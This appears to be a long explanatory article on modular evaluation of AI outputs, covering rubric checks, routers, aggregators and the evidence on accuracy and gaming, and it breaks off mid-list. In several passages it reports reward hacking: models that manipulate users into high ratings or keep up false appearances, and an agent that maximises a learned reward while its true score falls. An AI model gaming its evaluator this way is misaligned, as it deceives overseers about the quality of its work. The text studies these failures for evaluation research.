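# Splitting the evaluation of AI outputs into checks by specialist evaluators

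## What a modular evaluator is and what is claimed for it

A modular evaluator judges an AI model's output by splitting the question "is this good?" into narrow questions, giving each to an evaluator suited to it, and combining the answers. The usual alternative is a *single judge*, a language model that reads the whole output and returns one verdict. Both are now used to rank models, monitor products in use, and provide the training signal for new models, which human readers used to do. Advocates of the modular design say that it is more accurate, that people can see how it reached its verdicts, and that it is harder for a model to fool during training.

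### Why language models judge other models

Human readers set the standard for judging text, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Researchers therefore turned to formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a translation or a summary by its overlap with a reference text. These formulas cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time, but they need a reference that can be written in advance, which advice and essays seldom have. Researchers then turned to language models, as You, Cai and colleagues recount in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). A model that follows instructions can apply a written standard to free text as often as the budget allows, and on many open-ended tasks its verdicts come close to human ones.

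*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) distinguishes between using these judges to measure how good a model is and using them to improve it, mainly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards. A judge's mistakes in an evaluation put some models in the wrong order, but when the judge supplies the reward, they teach the model to repeat whatever the judge mistook for quality.

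The second problem is called *reward hacking*, in which a model in training raises its score while the quality that the score stands for stalls or falls. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and seems a fair proxy for whether a system benefits them. However, a system that learns to maximise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

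### What one score hides

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer delivery in three days, and a judge scores the conversation four out of ten. The bot may have invented the delivery time. It may have had no delivery data because the merchant never supplied any. Or it may have got the time right but then asked for an email address before an order number, against the merchant's written procedure. Luo and Gao (2026) describe evaluators for this sort of chatbot at Meta in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, and they stress that different people are responsible for fixing such failures. Engineers can repair a model, but they can only ask the merchant for missing data. A score of four doesn't show which failure occurred, so neither the engineers nor the merchant can tell from it what to fix.

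An obvious remedy, having the same judge list marks for accuracy, tone and so on beside its overall verdict, may fail because the marks may have little to do with the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that fits a regression to a judge's marks and overall verdicts over many outputs. The regression predicts the verdict from the marks, allowing squares and interactions as well as plain weights, and its R² is the share of the variation in the verdict that the marks explain. R² ranged from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A reader who took the second judge's marks as an explanation of its verdict would have been badly misled, though some of the unexplained variation may be noise rather than a hidden standard, and both models are now old.

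A verdict may also rest on presentation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gave classifiers only the surface form of two competing answers. These classifiers reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets, where guessing would reproduce about half. The highest figure was for human votes. A judge can therefore agree with the labels fairly often without considering the substance of the answers. This doesn't show that the human voters judged by presentation, since good answers may also tend to be better laid out.

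### The four parts and the notation

Each narrow question is a *check*. "Does the reply contradict the merchant's records?" is a check with a pass/fail answer, while other checks use a short scale. Papers also use the terms "criteria" and "rubric items" for checks. A *rubric* is the written list of checks for a task, often with weights. A *specialist evaluator* answers one check or one family of checks. It may be a model trained for the purpose, a general model with a narrow prompt, or an ordinary program that runs a test. The *router* decides which checks apply to a given output and which evaluator answers each. The *aggregator* is the rule or small model that combines the separate verdicts into one score or decision.

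José Faustino, in a post on the Alignment Forum, supplies a convenient notation. Let x be the prompt and a the answer. Evaluator k maps the pair to a score J_k(x, a), and the aggregator f maps the K scores to one:

f(J_1(x, a), J_2(x, a), …, J_K(x, a)).

For a pass/fail check, J_k is 1 or 0. The most common f is a weighted sum, w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K, often with a pass mark. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, uses this rule and passes an output when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. Alternatively, f can take the lowest score, apply logical conditions, or be fitted to human ratings. A single judge is the case K = 1, where there are no scores to combine. The router is not in the formula because it acts earlier, choosing which of the J_k run, so f must handle missing scores.

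In Meta's system, each evaluator covers one dimension, such as hallucination (stating invented facts) or procedure following, and returns a yes or no with a written reason. The evaluators run in parallel, and the system invokes only a subset of them for each conversation. They all draw their facts from a single store, so two evaluators cannot judge the same conversation against different delivery terms. A separate graph of rules combines their results. It first checks whether the customer's intent was clear and whether the conversation was spam. For a valid conversation, it records a capability gap if it finds any fault by the bot, and a knowledge gap if it finds any fault in the merchant's data. The conversation ends up in one of seven classes, from full resolution to "both gaps". Because the rules are separate from the evaluators, the team can redefine a metric without changing any prompts,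 but a change in the rules alone can also change the reported figures while the conversations stay the same. Luo and Gao claim no novelty for the splitting itself, which they call established practice.

To be modular, an evaluator must divide the question among its judges. Five models that each read the whole answer and vote on it are only a panel, because they all judge the same question. A survey by You et al. similarly excludes systems that repeat one overall scoring task under different role names.

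Each part of a modular evaluator can fail. The rubric may lack a check that matters. An evaluator may accept an output that fails its check (a *false pass*) or reject one that meets it (a *false fail*). The router may omit a needed check or send it to an unsuitable evaluator (a *routing error*). The rule f may turn correct verdicts into a poor decision. A single judge can also be wrong, but much of its appeal is that it needs no router or combining rule.

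### Older roots

Teachers debated whether to mark essays holistically or analytically long before computer scientists faced a similar choice. A holistic marker gives an essay one mark for its general impression, while an analytic marker judges each criterion separately. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton showed how far general impressions can diverge. They had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen, without trying to impose a common standard. On a nine-point scale, 94 per cent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between two readers was .31. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader, and five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good accounted for most of the rest.

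Analytic marking narrowed the spread of grades in a small randomised experiment. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) assigned 24 teachers to either analytic or holistic marking and had them grade the same student work. The analytic group agreed on 66 per cent of grades and the holistic group on 46 per cent, though the two groups ranked the students with nearly equal consistency (rank correlations of .97 and .94).

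*A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* (Yeo, Signorelli and colleagues, 2024), a larger study from an Australian medical school, found that two examiners differed by 6.63 marks on average under holistic marking and by 3.46 under analytic rubrics. But the school used holistic marking from 2016 to 2018 and analytic rubrics from 2019 to 2021, and the average difference fell every year: 8.04, 6.21, 5.60, 5.04, 3.45 and 3.26. There is no visible break when the method changed, so something else may have been reducing the difference all along. Agreement also stayed low under both methods, with correlations between examiners of .24 and .36.

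Holistic marking also rests on the belief that a piece of writing is greater than the sum of its parts, according to *Assessing the assessors*, a study of how examiners mark essays. If so, markers who score only the parts will miss something, however closely they agree. Language-model researchers have adopted both the terms and the dispute. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics into holistic, analytic and atomic ones. With an atomic rubric, the evaluator judges only whether an output meets a condition, not how well.

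The design also descends from proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. One is iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues. A human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the subanswers into an answer. The model trains on these combined answers, the expert can ask the improved model harder subquestions, and the cycle repeats. In tests on five toy algorithmic problems, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. A fixed program did the splitting, so the tests don't show whether people can split messy real questions. Christiano and colleagues also concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem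 independently can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

A thought experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is even closer to a modular evaluator. A user wants to train a model to write fantasy novels but cannot read every draft. Assistants therefore summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, each of which is easier than writing a novel. The user then rewards the model based on their reports. If a fixed rule replaced the user, the result would be a modular evaluator. The paper warns that the split has to be exhaustive, because the model may take any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. This warning applies equally to later proposals of this kind.

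### Expert orchestration

The position paper *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites iterated amplification as one of the precedents for a broader proposal, *expert orchestration*. It proposes replacing the "monolith", the large general model to which most people now bring every query, with many specialised models supported by judges and routers. Independent judges would assess the models, each for a different quality such as factual accuracy, legality, ethics or bias. Routers would use the judges' scores, together with cost, speed and the user's stated preferences, to choose which model answers each query. A router can choose in advance, by predicting from the query alone which model will do well, or afterwards, by collecting several answers and keeping the one a judge scores highest.

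Much of the argument for modular evaluators is by analogy. General practitioners don't perform brain surgery, and markets, multicellular organisms and (on some accounts) the human mind all divide their labour. Condorcet's jury theorem supports using many independent judges rather than one. The technical premise is that a single set of parameters cannot serve every domain, because improving a model in one domain tends to damage it in another.

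The paper claims three benefits for this design. The first is transparency, because judges that are independent of the models would let users compare the models' strengths and weaknesses in each domain. The second is control, because a user who needs a legally sound answer could put legality first for that request. The third is fewer single points of failure. If one model plans a task, another reviews the plan and others carry out the steps, no single model controls the whole task, and an operator can replace any model that seems untrustworthy.

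The routers in this proposal send *user queries* to *answering models*, and the argument about single points of failure also concerns those models. Using a router to send checks to evaluators is a natural extension of the idea, but the evidence doesn't automatically apply to it. For instance, Quirke and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which cut the cost of getting answers of similar quality by up to 2.4 times by trying models one at a time until an answer satisfied a judge. The paper also cites a finding that a router of this kind is only about as good as the judge behind it, so the whole scheme depends on the judges. If a router picks a weak answering model, a judge may still catch the poor answer, but if a router leaves out a needed check, there may be no later step that catches the omission.

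Six of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion. Faustino's post grew out of a 48-hour hackathon that Martian hosted with the research group Apart. The paper grants that running several models may add delay and overhead, but argues that small specialists will look cheaper as general models grow. It also responds to the objection that general models are already good enough, claiming that specialists consistently beat them where the stakes are high or the knowledge is deep. For evaluators, at least, that claim needs to be tested by experiment.

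### The three claims

The case for modular evaluators consists of claims about accuracy, inspection and gaming. A system could satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

Splitting is said to make verdicts more *accurate* partly by reducing overload. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that must weigh many dimensions in one pass falls back on coarse scores that miss particulars. Separation may also limit the *halo*, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to pull the scores on separate checks together. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes a statistical argument for rewards built from rubrics, which depends on the checks having independent errors. If they do, and each error has variance σ², the average of K equally weighted checks has an error of variance σ²/K, so sixteen checks would cut the typical error to a quarter.

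Advocates can also cite *Thomson* (2026), which describes a judge of legal answers that separately scores precision (roughly, whether what the answer states is right) and recall (roughly, whether it covers what it should). The split closed most of the gap between a naive judge and agreement among human experts. The same model produced both scores, so the gain cannot have come from using specialist models. But the system drew its criteria from a reference answer to each question, so the gain may come as much from those criteria as from the split. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues reports a contrary result, in which a single judge with a detailed rubric did better than separate atomic checks on tasks that demanded completeness, since omissions are harder to see when an answer is checked piece by piece.

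The claim about *inspection* is the most straightforward, because a modular evaluator leaves a record. *AsymmetryZero*, for example, stores which checks passed, which failed, how much weight each carried and where the judges on a check disagreed. Under a weighted sum, changing the verdict on check k by some amount changes the total by exactly w_k times that amount, so anyone can trace a lost point to its source. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether evaluator k reached its verdict for the reason stated in the check. Yeo and colleagues mention studies suggesting that some human examiners decide on a mark first and then use the criteria to justify it.

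The claim about *gaming* matters most in training, where a model is constantly optimized against its evaluator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an Atari experiment in which an agent was trained against a single, frozen reward model. The agent earned more and more of the learned reward while its actual game score plummeted. Faustino argues that many evaluators should be harder to game than one because a trick that fools one judge need not fool the rest, and the biases of enough independent judges should cancel out. Chen and colleagues add that an explicit check, which can be verified on its own, leaves less room for a misleading overall impression.

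A long-standing objection is that a rubric can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might be bloated, overconfident or subtly false. A model in training can drift into any of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case consistent with this, in which the model earned more reward from its rubrics, mostly by including more of what they required, while the quality of its answers as judged without the rubrics fell.

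## How to split a judgement into checks

A rubric writer first lists what a good answer must do. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot, "I take warfarin, a blood thinner. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" A pharmacist might want the reply to warn of bleeding, suggest a safer painkiller, explain when to get help, and be accurate and easy to understand. The writer then turns each requirement into a question with one answer, and checks the list for gaps, overlaps and compound questions.

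### Writing the questions

Each check should test only one condition. "Does the answer name the signs of serious bleeding and tell the patient to get urgent help?" tests two, so it has no right answer when the reply does only one of them. For this reason, the annotators for *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) split every criterion that joined conditions with "and". Their rules also guard against overlap, which penalises one mistake twice; ambiguity, which lets judges read the same check differently; and implicit facts, which the evaluator has to supply. For example, "Does the answer suggest the right painkiller?" requires the evaluator to know which painkiller is right, so the check should name the drug, as in "Does the answer name paracetamol?"

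*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes similar rules for experts who wrote checks for 528 reasoning problems. Each check had to cover one point and make sense without the reference answer, so "calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" was acceptable but "calculates the length of side AB" was not. Together, a problem's checks had to cover everything required without overlapping. The median problem has six checks.

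For the patient's question, with the hospital's leaflet on blood thinners as the reference, these rules might produce ten checks:

1. Does the answer warn that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner? (critical)
2. Does it advise against taking ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees?
3. Does it name paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative?
4. Does it name at least two signs of serious bleeding, such as black stools or vomiting blood?
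5. Does it tell the patient to get urgent help if signs of serious bleeding appear?
6. Does it tell the patient to keep taking the blood thinner as prescribed?
7. Does it warn that similar painkillers, such as naproxen, carry the same risk?
8. Does the leaflet support every medical statement in the answer?
9. Is the tone calm?
10. Is the answer no longer than 200 words?

Check 1 is critical because an answer that fails it is unsafe, whatever else it gets right.

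The writer can test the list by applying it to a few real answers, good and bad. An answer that never mentions bleeding fails checks 1, 4 and 5, so one omission counts three times. That may be reasonable for such a dangerous omission, but the writer should choose it deliberately. The list also has no check for what a patient should do if they have already taken ibuprofen. The writer can add a check for each gap they notice, and an open check for any they miss, such as "Does the answer include everything else in the leaflet that this patient needs?"

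Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested an open check of this kind on security reports on synthetic cloud systems. Twelve left out a real weakness that the rubric writers had not known about. A rubric with an open check failed all twelve reports, while a carefully written rubric without one failed none.

Ambiguity is harder to test for. Disagreement between judges may be a sign of it, and Patel and colleagues had checks rewritten when judges repeatedly reported low confidence in them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model rewrite the checks on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and casual dialogues,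 neither kind of agreement showed a gain that met the preregistered criteria. Judges can evidently agree on a reading of a check that differs from the human one, so a writer needs some human verdicts to compare with the judges' to know whether a check means what it should.

### Claims, reference points and dimensions

These checks come from three ways of splitting a judgement, each of which misses something. Checks 1 to 7 come from splitting the *reference*, here the leaflet, into the points that an answer should include. For check 8, an evaluator splits the *answer* into claims and looks up each one. Tone and length are *dimensions* of quality, which apply to almost any answer.

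Splitting an answer into claims became a common way to evaluate language models with FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had models write biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements that each carry one piece of information), and had annotators look these up in Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If A_y is the list of facts in answer y and C is the knowledge source, the answer's score is

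f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[C supports a],

the share of its facts that the source supports. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, averaged 58 per cent, with about 35 facts per biography. The formula assumes that support is beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to this. Medical advice does not, since a wrong maximum dose matters far more than a wrong date for a drug's approval.

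This score doesn't detect omissions. Suppose the chatbot replies only that paracetamol is usually the better choice for a sore knee and that the patient should follow the dose on the packet. The leaflet supports both claims, so f(y) = 1, although the reply never mentions bleeding. The sum runs only over A_y, the answer's own claims, so a missing warning doesn't affect it. When the source supports every claim in an answer, the writer can delete any of them without lowering the score, as long as one remains. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, not recall, and that a model may raise it by stating fewer facts.

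Splitting the reference reverses the sum. If A_r is the list of points in reference r, the score is

g(y) = (1/|A_r|) Σ_{a ∈ A_r} 1[y covers a].

Now the missing warning counts as a zero. But invented claims don't affect the score, so a reply could cover every point in the leaflet, add that two ibuprofen a day are harmless, and still score 1. The score also depends on what the reference includes. If the leaflet mentions when doctors first prescribed warfarin, an evaluator that applies the check literally will mark the reply down for leaving out the date.

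Dimensions need no reference, and they can cover qualities such as tone that a list of facts can't. But they are vague. The question "Is the answer complete?" leaves the evaluator to decide what a complete answer must include, which is most of what the rubric was meant to specify.

### An experiment on what to split

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared these ways of splitting directly. A judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete candidate counted as partially supported. Zhang tested four prompts. The first had the judge list the candidate's claims and look for each in the reference. The second had it list the reference's claims and look for each in the candidate, and the third asked for both. The fourth gave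 the judge a holistic rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, and told it not to list claims. Every judge made each judgement in a single call, so the experiment tests what to split but not whether separate evaluators help.

There were three datasets of 400 rows, two rows for each of 200 questions. One row of each pair was an exact copy of the reference, labelled as supported. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the other row was a wrong answer. In ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need an answer for each reading, it covered only half of the readings. In QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, it gave half the list. The ASQA results, as percentages of rows that the judge labelled correctly, were:

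| What the judge split | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet-4.6 | Tokens compared with holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 | 16–19% more |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 | – |
| The reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | not run | 28–29% more |
| Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | not run | 71–74% more |

Splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points worse than not splitting, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21 points better. Almost all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. When GPT-4.1 split the candidate, it recognised only 16 per cent of them as incomplete, compared with 87 per cent when it split the reference. One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for the arch, and the candidate gave only the earlier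 date. Opus-4.6 rated this answer fully supported when it split the candidate, but partially supported when it used the holistic rubric or split the reference.

The prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, which could have explained the result, so Zhang tested a version that did, using 50 rows and Opus-4.6. Accuracy stayed at 78 per cent, against 88 to 94 per cent for three wordings of the holistic rubric. Splitting the candidate and the reference in the same call was also worse than splitting the reference alone, possibly because the extra work makes the reference split less effective.

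On QAMPARI the holistic rubric again beat splitting the candidate, by 2 to 7 points, and used far fewer tokens because the judge didn't have to copy out long lists. Splitting the reference matched the holistic rubric there but used 63 to 69 per cent more tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. This fits the arithmetic above, because a misconception is something the answer states and so appears in a list of the answer's claims.

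These results depend heavily on how Zhang made the labels. An ASQA row counted as incomplete because a program had removed half of the reference's answers, and a judge that splits the reference looks for exactly those omissions. Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand, and against those labels the ranking of the three methods reversed. Opus-4.6 had matched 53 of the constructed labels when splitting the candidate, 55 with the holistic rubric and 59 when splitting the reference, but it matched 54, 52 and 50 of the hand labels. The other two judges showed the same reversal. It came from nine incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered good enough. For instance, one correctly gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress had passed it.

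Sixty rows labelled by one person show that the best split depends on whether an omission counts as a fault, though they can't show what people in general would prefer. For the patient on warfarin, omitting the bleeding warning is plainly a fault, but omitting warfarin's history plainly isn't. So the writer should split the reference and then delete the points that the patient doesn't need.

### Generating the checks automatically

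Each GIM problem took about 11 person-hours, including writing and reviewing the question, the reference answer and the checks. Few organisations can do that much work for every question a chatbot receives, so many have a language model write the checks.

The simplest way is to show a model the question and ask for a rubric. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) did this with a prompt that told the model to act as a physician, rely only on the conversation, and give positive points for good behaviour and negative points for harmful behaviour. The resulting checks did not closely match those physicians had written for the same questions. They matched better when the prompt also included physicians' checks for similar questions. The model was small (Qwen3-14B), and a stronger one might need less help.

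Poor checks can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers for 350 pairs from a benchmark called JudgeBench. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric, and 42.9 per cent with checks that it had written from the question alone. When it read eight sample answers before writing the checks, it reached 66.8 per cent. Shen and colleagues then refined such checks with a loop of splitting and filtering:

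1. A model reads the question and the eight sample answers and proposes checks.
2. If more than two of the samples pass a check, the check is too broad, and the model splits it into finer ones.
3. A filter discards any check that favours an answer from a weak model over one from a strong model.
4. Another filter discards checks that overlap or conflict with others on the list.
5. The loop repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

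The average list grew from 7.4 checks to about 20. Accuracy rose to 70.0 per cent with equal weights, and to 73.3 per cent with weights that discounted correlated checks. These gains depended heavily on which models supplied the samples. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two sources, accuracy with equal weights fell to 54.3 per cent, slightly below that of the judge without a rubric. The procedure is also expensive, according to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which reproduces it as a baseline, and most of the cost comes before the judge scores any answers.

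The filters favour checks that distinguish between answers, which aren't always the checks that matter. All eight samples should warn the patient about bleeding, but if they all do, the loop would treat the check for that warning as one that needs splitting. The filter that compares a weak and a strong model has a similar flaw. Shen and colleagues concede that people may sometimes prefer the more cautious or shorter answer, even if it comes from the weaker model, and they recommend turning the filter off in such domains.

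Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, borrowed the prompt for proposing checks but replaced the loop with filters that run afterwards. They generated an average of 12.9 checks for each of 1,000 Brazilian Portuguese conversations and tried them on answers from 16 models. They then deleted checks that every model passed or every model failed, checks that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and checks whose verdict changed when they repeated the same run. This removed 35 per cent of the checks and widened the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking from 2.2 to 3.3 points out of 100. The wider gap makes the benchmark better at ranking models, but the same filters could be dangerous in a hospital. If all 16 models warned of bleeding, the filters would delete the check for that warning, which the hospital needs to catch the rare answer that leaves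 the warning out.

Generated checks also tend to demand too much. In the security experiment by Asgari and colleagues, six hand-written checks per system passed about 96 per cent of the correct reports, while twelve generated ones passed about 4 per cent. Both sets failed every flawed report. Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. A developer who tests a rubric mostly on flawed outputs will not notice that it is too strict, because if 90 per cent of the outputs are flawed, a rubric that fails everything is right 90 per cent of the time.

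Asking a model to review the checks made them less accurate. Over four rounds, Claude Opus added so many requirements to the hand-written rubric that the share of correct reports passing it fell from 97 to 6 per cent. It also deleted the open check for missing weaknesses from another rubric, in one case calling the check vague. That rubric had failed every report with an unexpected omission, but without the check it failed only 8 to 25 per cent of them.

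To find out what the reviewing models were deleting, Asgari and colleagues divided the responsibility for each verdict among the checks. Their rubrics failed a report if it failed any check. If a report fails n checks, each of them receives 1/n of the responsibility. The researchers prove that this share is the check's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. The share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A check makes a unique catch when it alone fails a flawed report, so deleting it would let that report pass. The reviewing models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had made a unique catch and only two carried any blame. A check with no credit may still be necessary, because the labelled reports may not include the flaw it is meant to find.

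A small number of human-style labels did help. Asgari and colleagues started with a generated rubric that passed only 5.6 per cent of correct reports. A model then saw 36 reports labelled pass or fail and revised the rubric once. The revised rubric passed more than 80 per cent of correct reports without catching fewer flaws. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (Meng and Mao, 2025) uses labels from the start. Its program searches for scoring rules by adding criteria or making them stricter or more lenient, and keeps the changes that bring a model's scores closer to human scores. On student essays, Qwen-7B's agreement with human graders was 0.29 when it scored directly, 0.12 when it first made up its own criteria, and 0.32 with the learned rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

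### How fine to go

Coarse checks often fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Dhole and Agichtein had judge models of various sizes score a physician's answer and a bad answer to the same medical question. The judges used no rubric, five general dimensions, 37 more specific checks shared across many questions, or checks written for that question. They identified the physician's answer most often with the question-specific checks. Both answers often passed the coarser checks, which produced many ties. But the bad answers came from a model told to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. Such answers are likely to miss the point of the question, which is what question-specific checks detect, so the advantage may be smaller for ordinary mistakes.

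More checks do not always help, even when they are specific. Asgari and colleagues varied the number of general checks on two human-labelled datasets. One contains conversation summaries, and the other contains answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied texts. An output had to pass every check.

| Number of checks | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries failed | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses failed |
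|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall verdict) | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Using ten checks instead of three on the second dataset rejected another 36 per cent of the faithful responses and caught hardly any more unfaithful ones. One check prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supported. It failed about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages requires some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

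When an answer must pass every check, the errors of even good checks add up. If each of ten checks independently fails 5 per cent of good answers, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of good answers pass them all, though no single check would look faulty. Yet when Asgari and colleagues increased their hand-written security checks from two to four to six, the share of flawed reports that failed rose from 52 to 74 to 100 per cent, and the share of correct reports that passed didn't change. Each of those checks covered a flaw that the others missed and required nothing that a correct report lacked.

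Shen and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of adding checks when the scores are summed instead. Suppose m equally weighted checks each favour the better of two answers by an average of μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two checks has correlation ρ. Then

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

If ρ is zero, every new check lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.2, ten checks are equivalent to only 3.6 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 4.2, and no number of checks is equivalent to more than five. Splitting "names the signs of bleeding" into a separate check for each sign would probably add little, since an answer that names one sign usually names others. The formula also assumes that every check favours the better answer on average, but many generated checks don't.

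Splitting a question into pieces brings only a small benefit by itself. Han and Kim found that merely presenting a rubric as a list of narrower criteria slightly lowered agreement between judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared marking several criteria in one call with marking each in its own call. For one essay question, separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement with human markers on organisation from 0.448 to 0.497, but lowered it on spelling and grammar from 0.388 to 0.362. Adding three example essays and more context to the separate calls raised the two figures to 0.544 and 0.472. Llama-3.1-70B gained little from either change. Once a check is clear, adding examples of a pass and a fail may therefore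 help more than splitting it again.

A check is worth splitting if real answers often pass one half of it and fail the other, and if a human reader would care which half failed. For example, a check that an answer lists the signs of bleeding and advises getting urgent help is worth splitting, because a patient who knows the signs but not what to do about them is still in danger.

### Qualities that belong to the whole answer

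Checks on separate parts of a reply can miss faults in how the parts fit together. A reply might advise the patient against ibuprofen and then say that it is best taken with food. The leaflet may well support both statements, and the reply can pass all ten checks, but the patient may conclude that ibuprofen is fine after a meal. Another reply might include every point but in the wrong proportion, with 180 words on knee exercises and painkillers and the bleeding warning in the last line, where the patient is likely to miss it. The tone can also be wrong, since warnings that are reasonable separately can add up to a frightening message.

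Splitting an answer into claims can change what they mean. "Ibuprofen is safe for a few days" is dangerous advice for this patient, but harmless in a sentence that starts "For people who don't take a blood thinner". An evaluator that sees only the extracted claim can't tell whether the answer included that condition.

There is little direct evidence on how much gets lost this way. The closest is from Asgari and colleagues, who gave a judge their ten faithfulness checks as a single paragraph and asked for one overall verdict. It passed 75 per cent of the faithful responses, compared with 41 per cent when the same checks were given as a list. They attribute the difference to how the verdicts combine, because a judge that reads the criteria together doesn't fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference. On the security reports, the paragraph and the list gave almost identical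 results, so the loss depends on how many borderline cases the checks create.

The writer can cover some of these qualities with checks on the whole answer, such as "Does any part of the answer contradict another?" or "Does the bleeding warning come before the advice on other painkillers?" The question about order is narrow enough for almost any evaluator, but to check for contradictions an evaluator must hold the whole answer in mind at once, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

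## Choosing an evaluator for each check

The ten checks for the warfarin question require different abilities. Check 10 requires only a word count, check 8 requires looking things up in the leaflet, and check 9 requires some sense of how a worried patient would read the answer. A system can assign each check to an ordinary program, a fact checker that retrieves evidence, a general language model with a suitable prompt, or a model trained to judge.

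### Programs

A program suits any check that the writer can state as an exact rule, such as a word limit, a file format or a sum. It uses almost no compute, and it gives the same verdict every time, regardless of style. Language models can do badly on such checks. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for rubric-based judging, reports a test in which a judge's recall was 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, so it missed most of the wordy outputs.

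A program can also collect evidence for a model to judge. The evaluator in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) gives a model the code along with the results of syntax checks, compilation and tests, and labels each result so that the model can cite it. The model still judges whether the code solves the problem, but it can use the compiler's result to tell whether the code compiles.

However, most checks concern meaning, which programs can miss because they match characters. For example, a program that checks whether a reply recommends paracetamol by searching for the word would pass a reply that told the patient to avoid it.

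### Fact checkers that search

FActScore compared a biography's claims with Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), extended the idea to any topic by searching the web. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the drug.
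3. It discards facts that have no bearing on the question.
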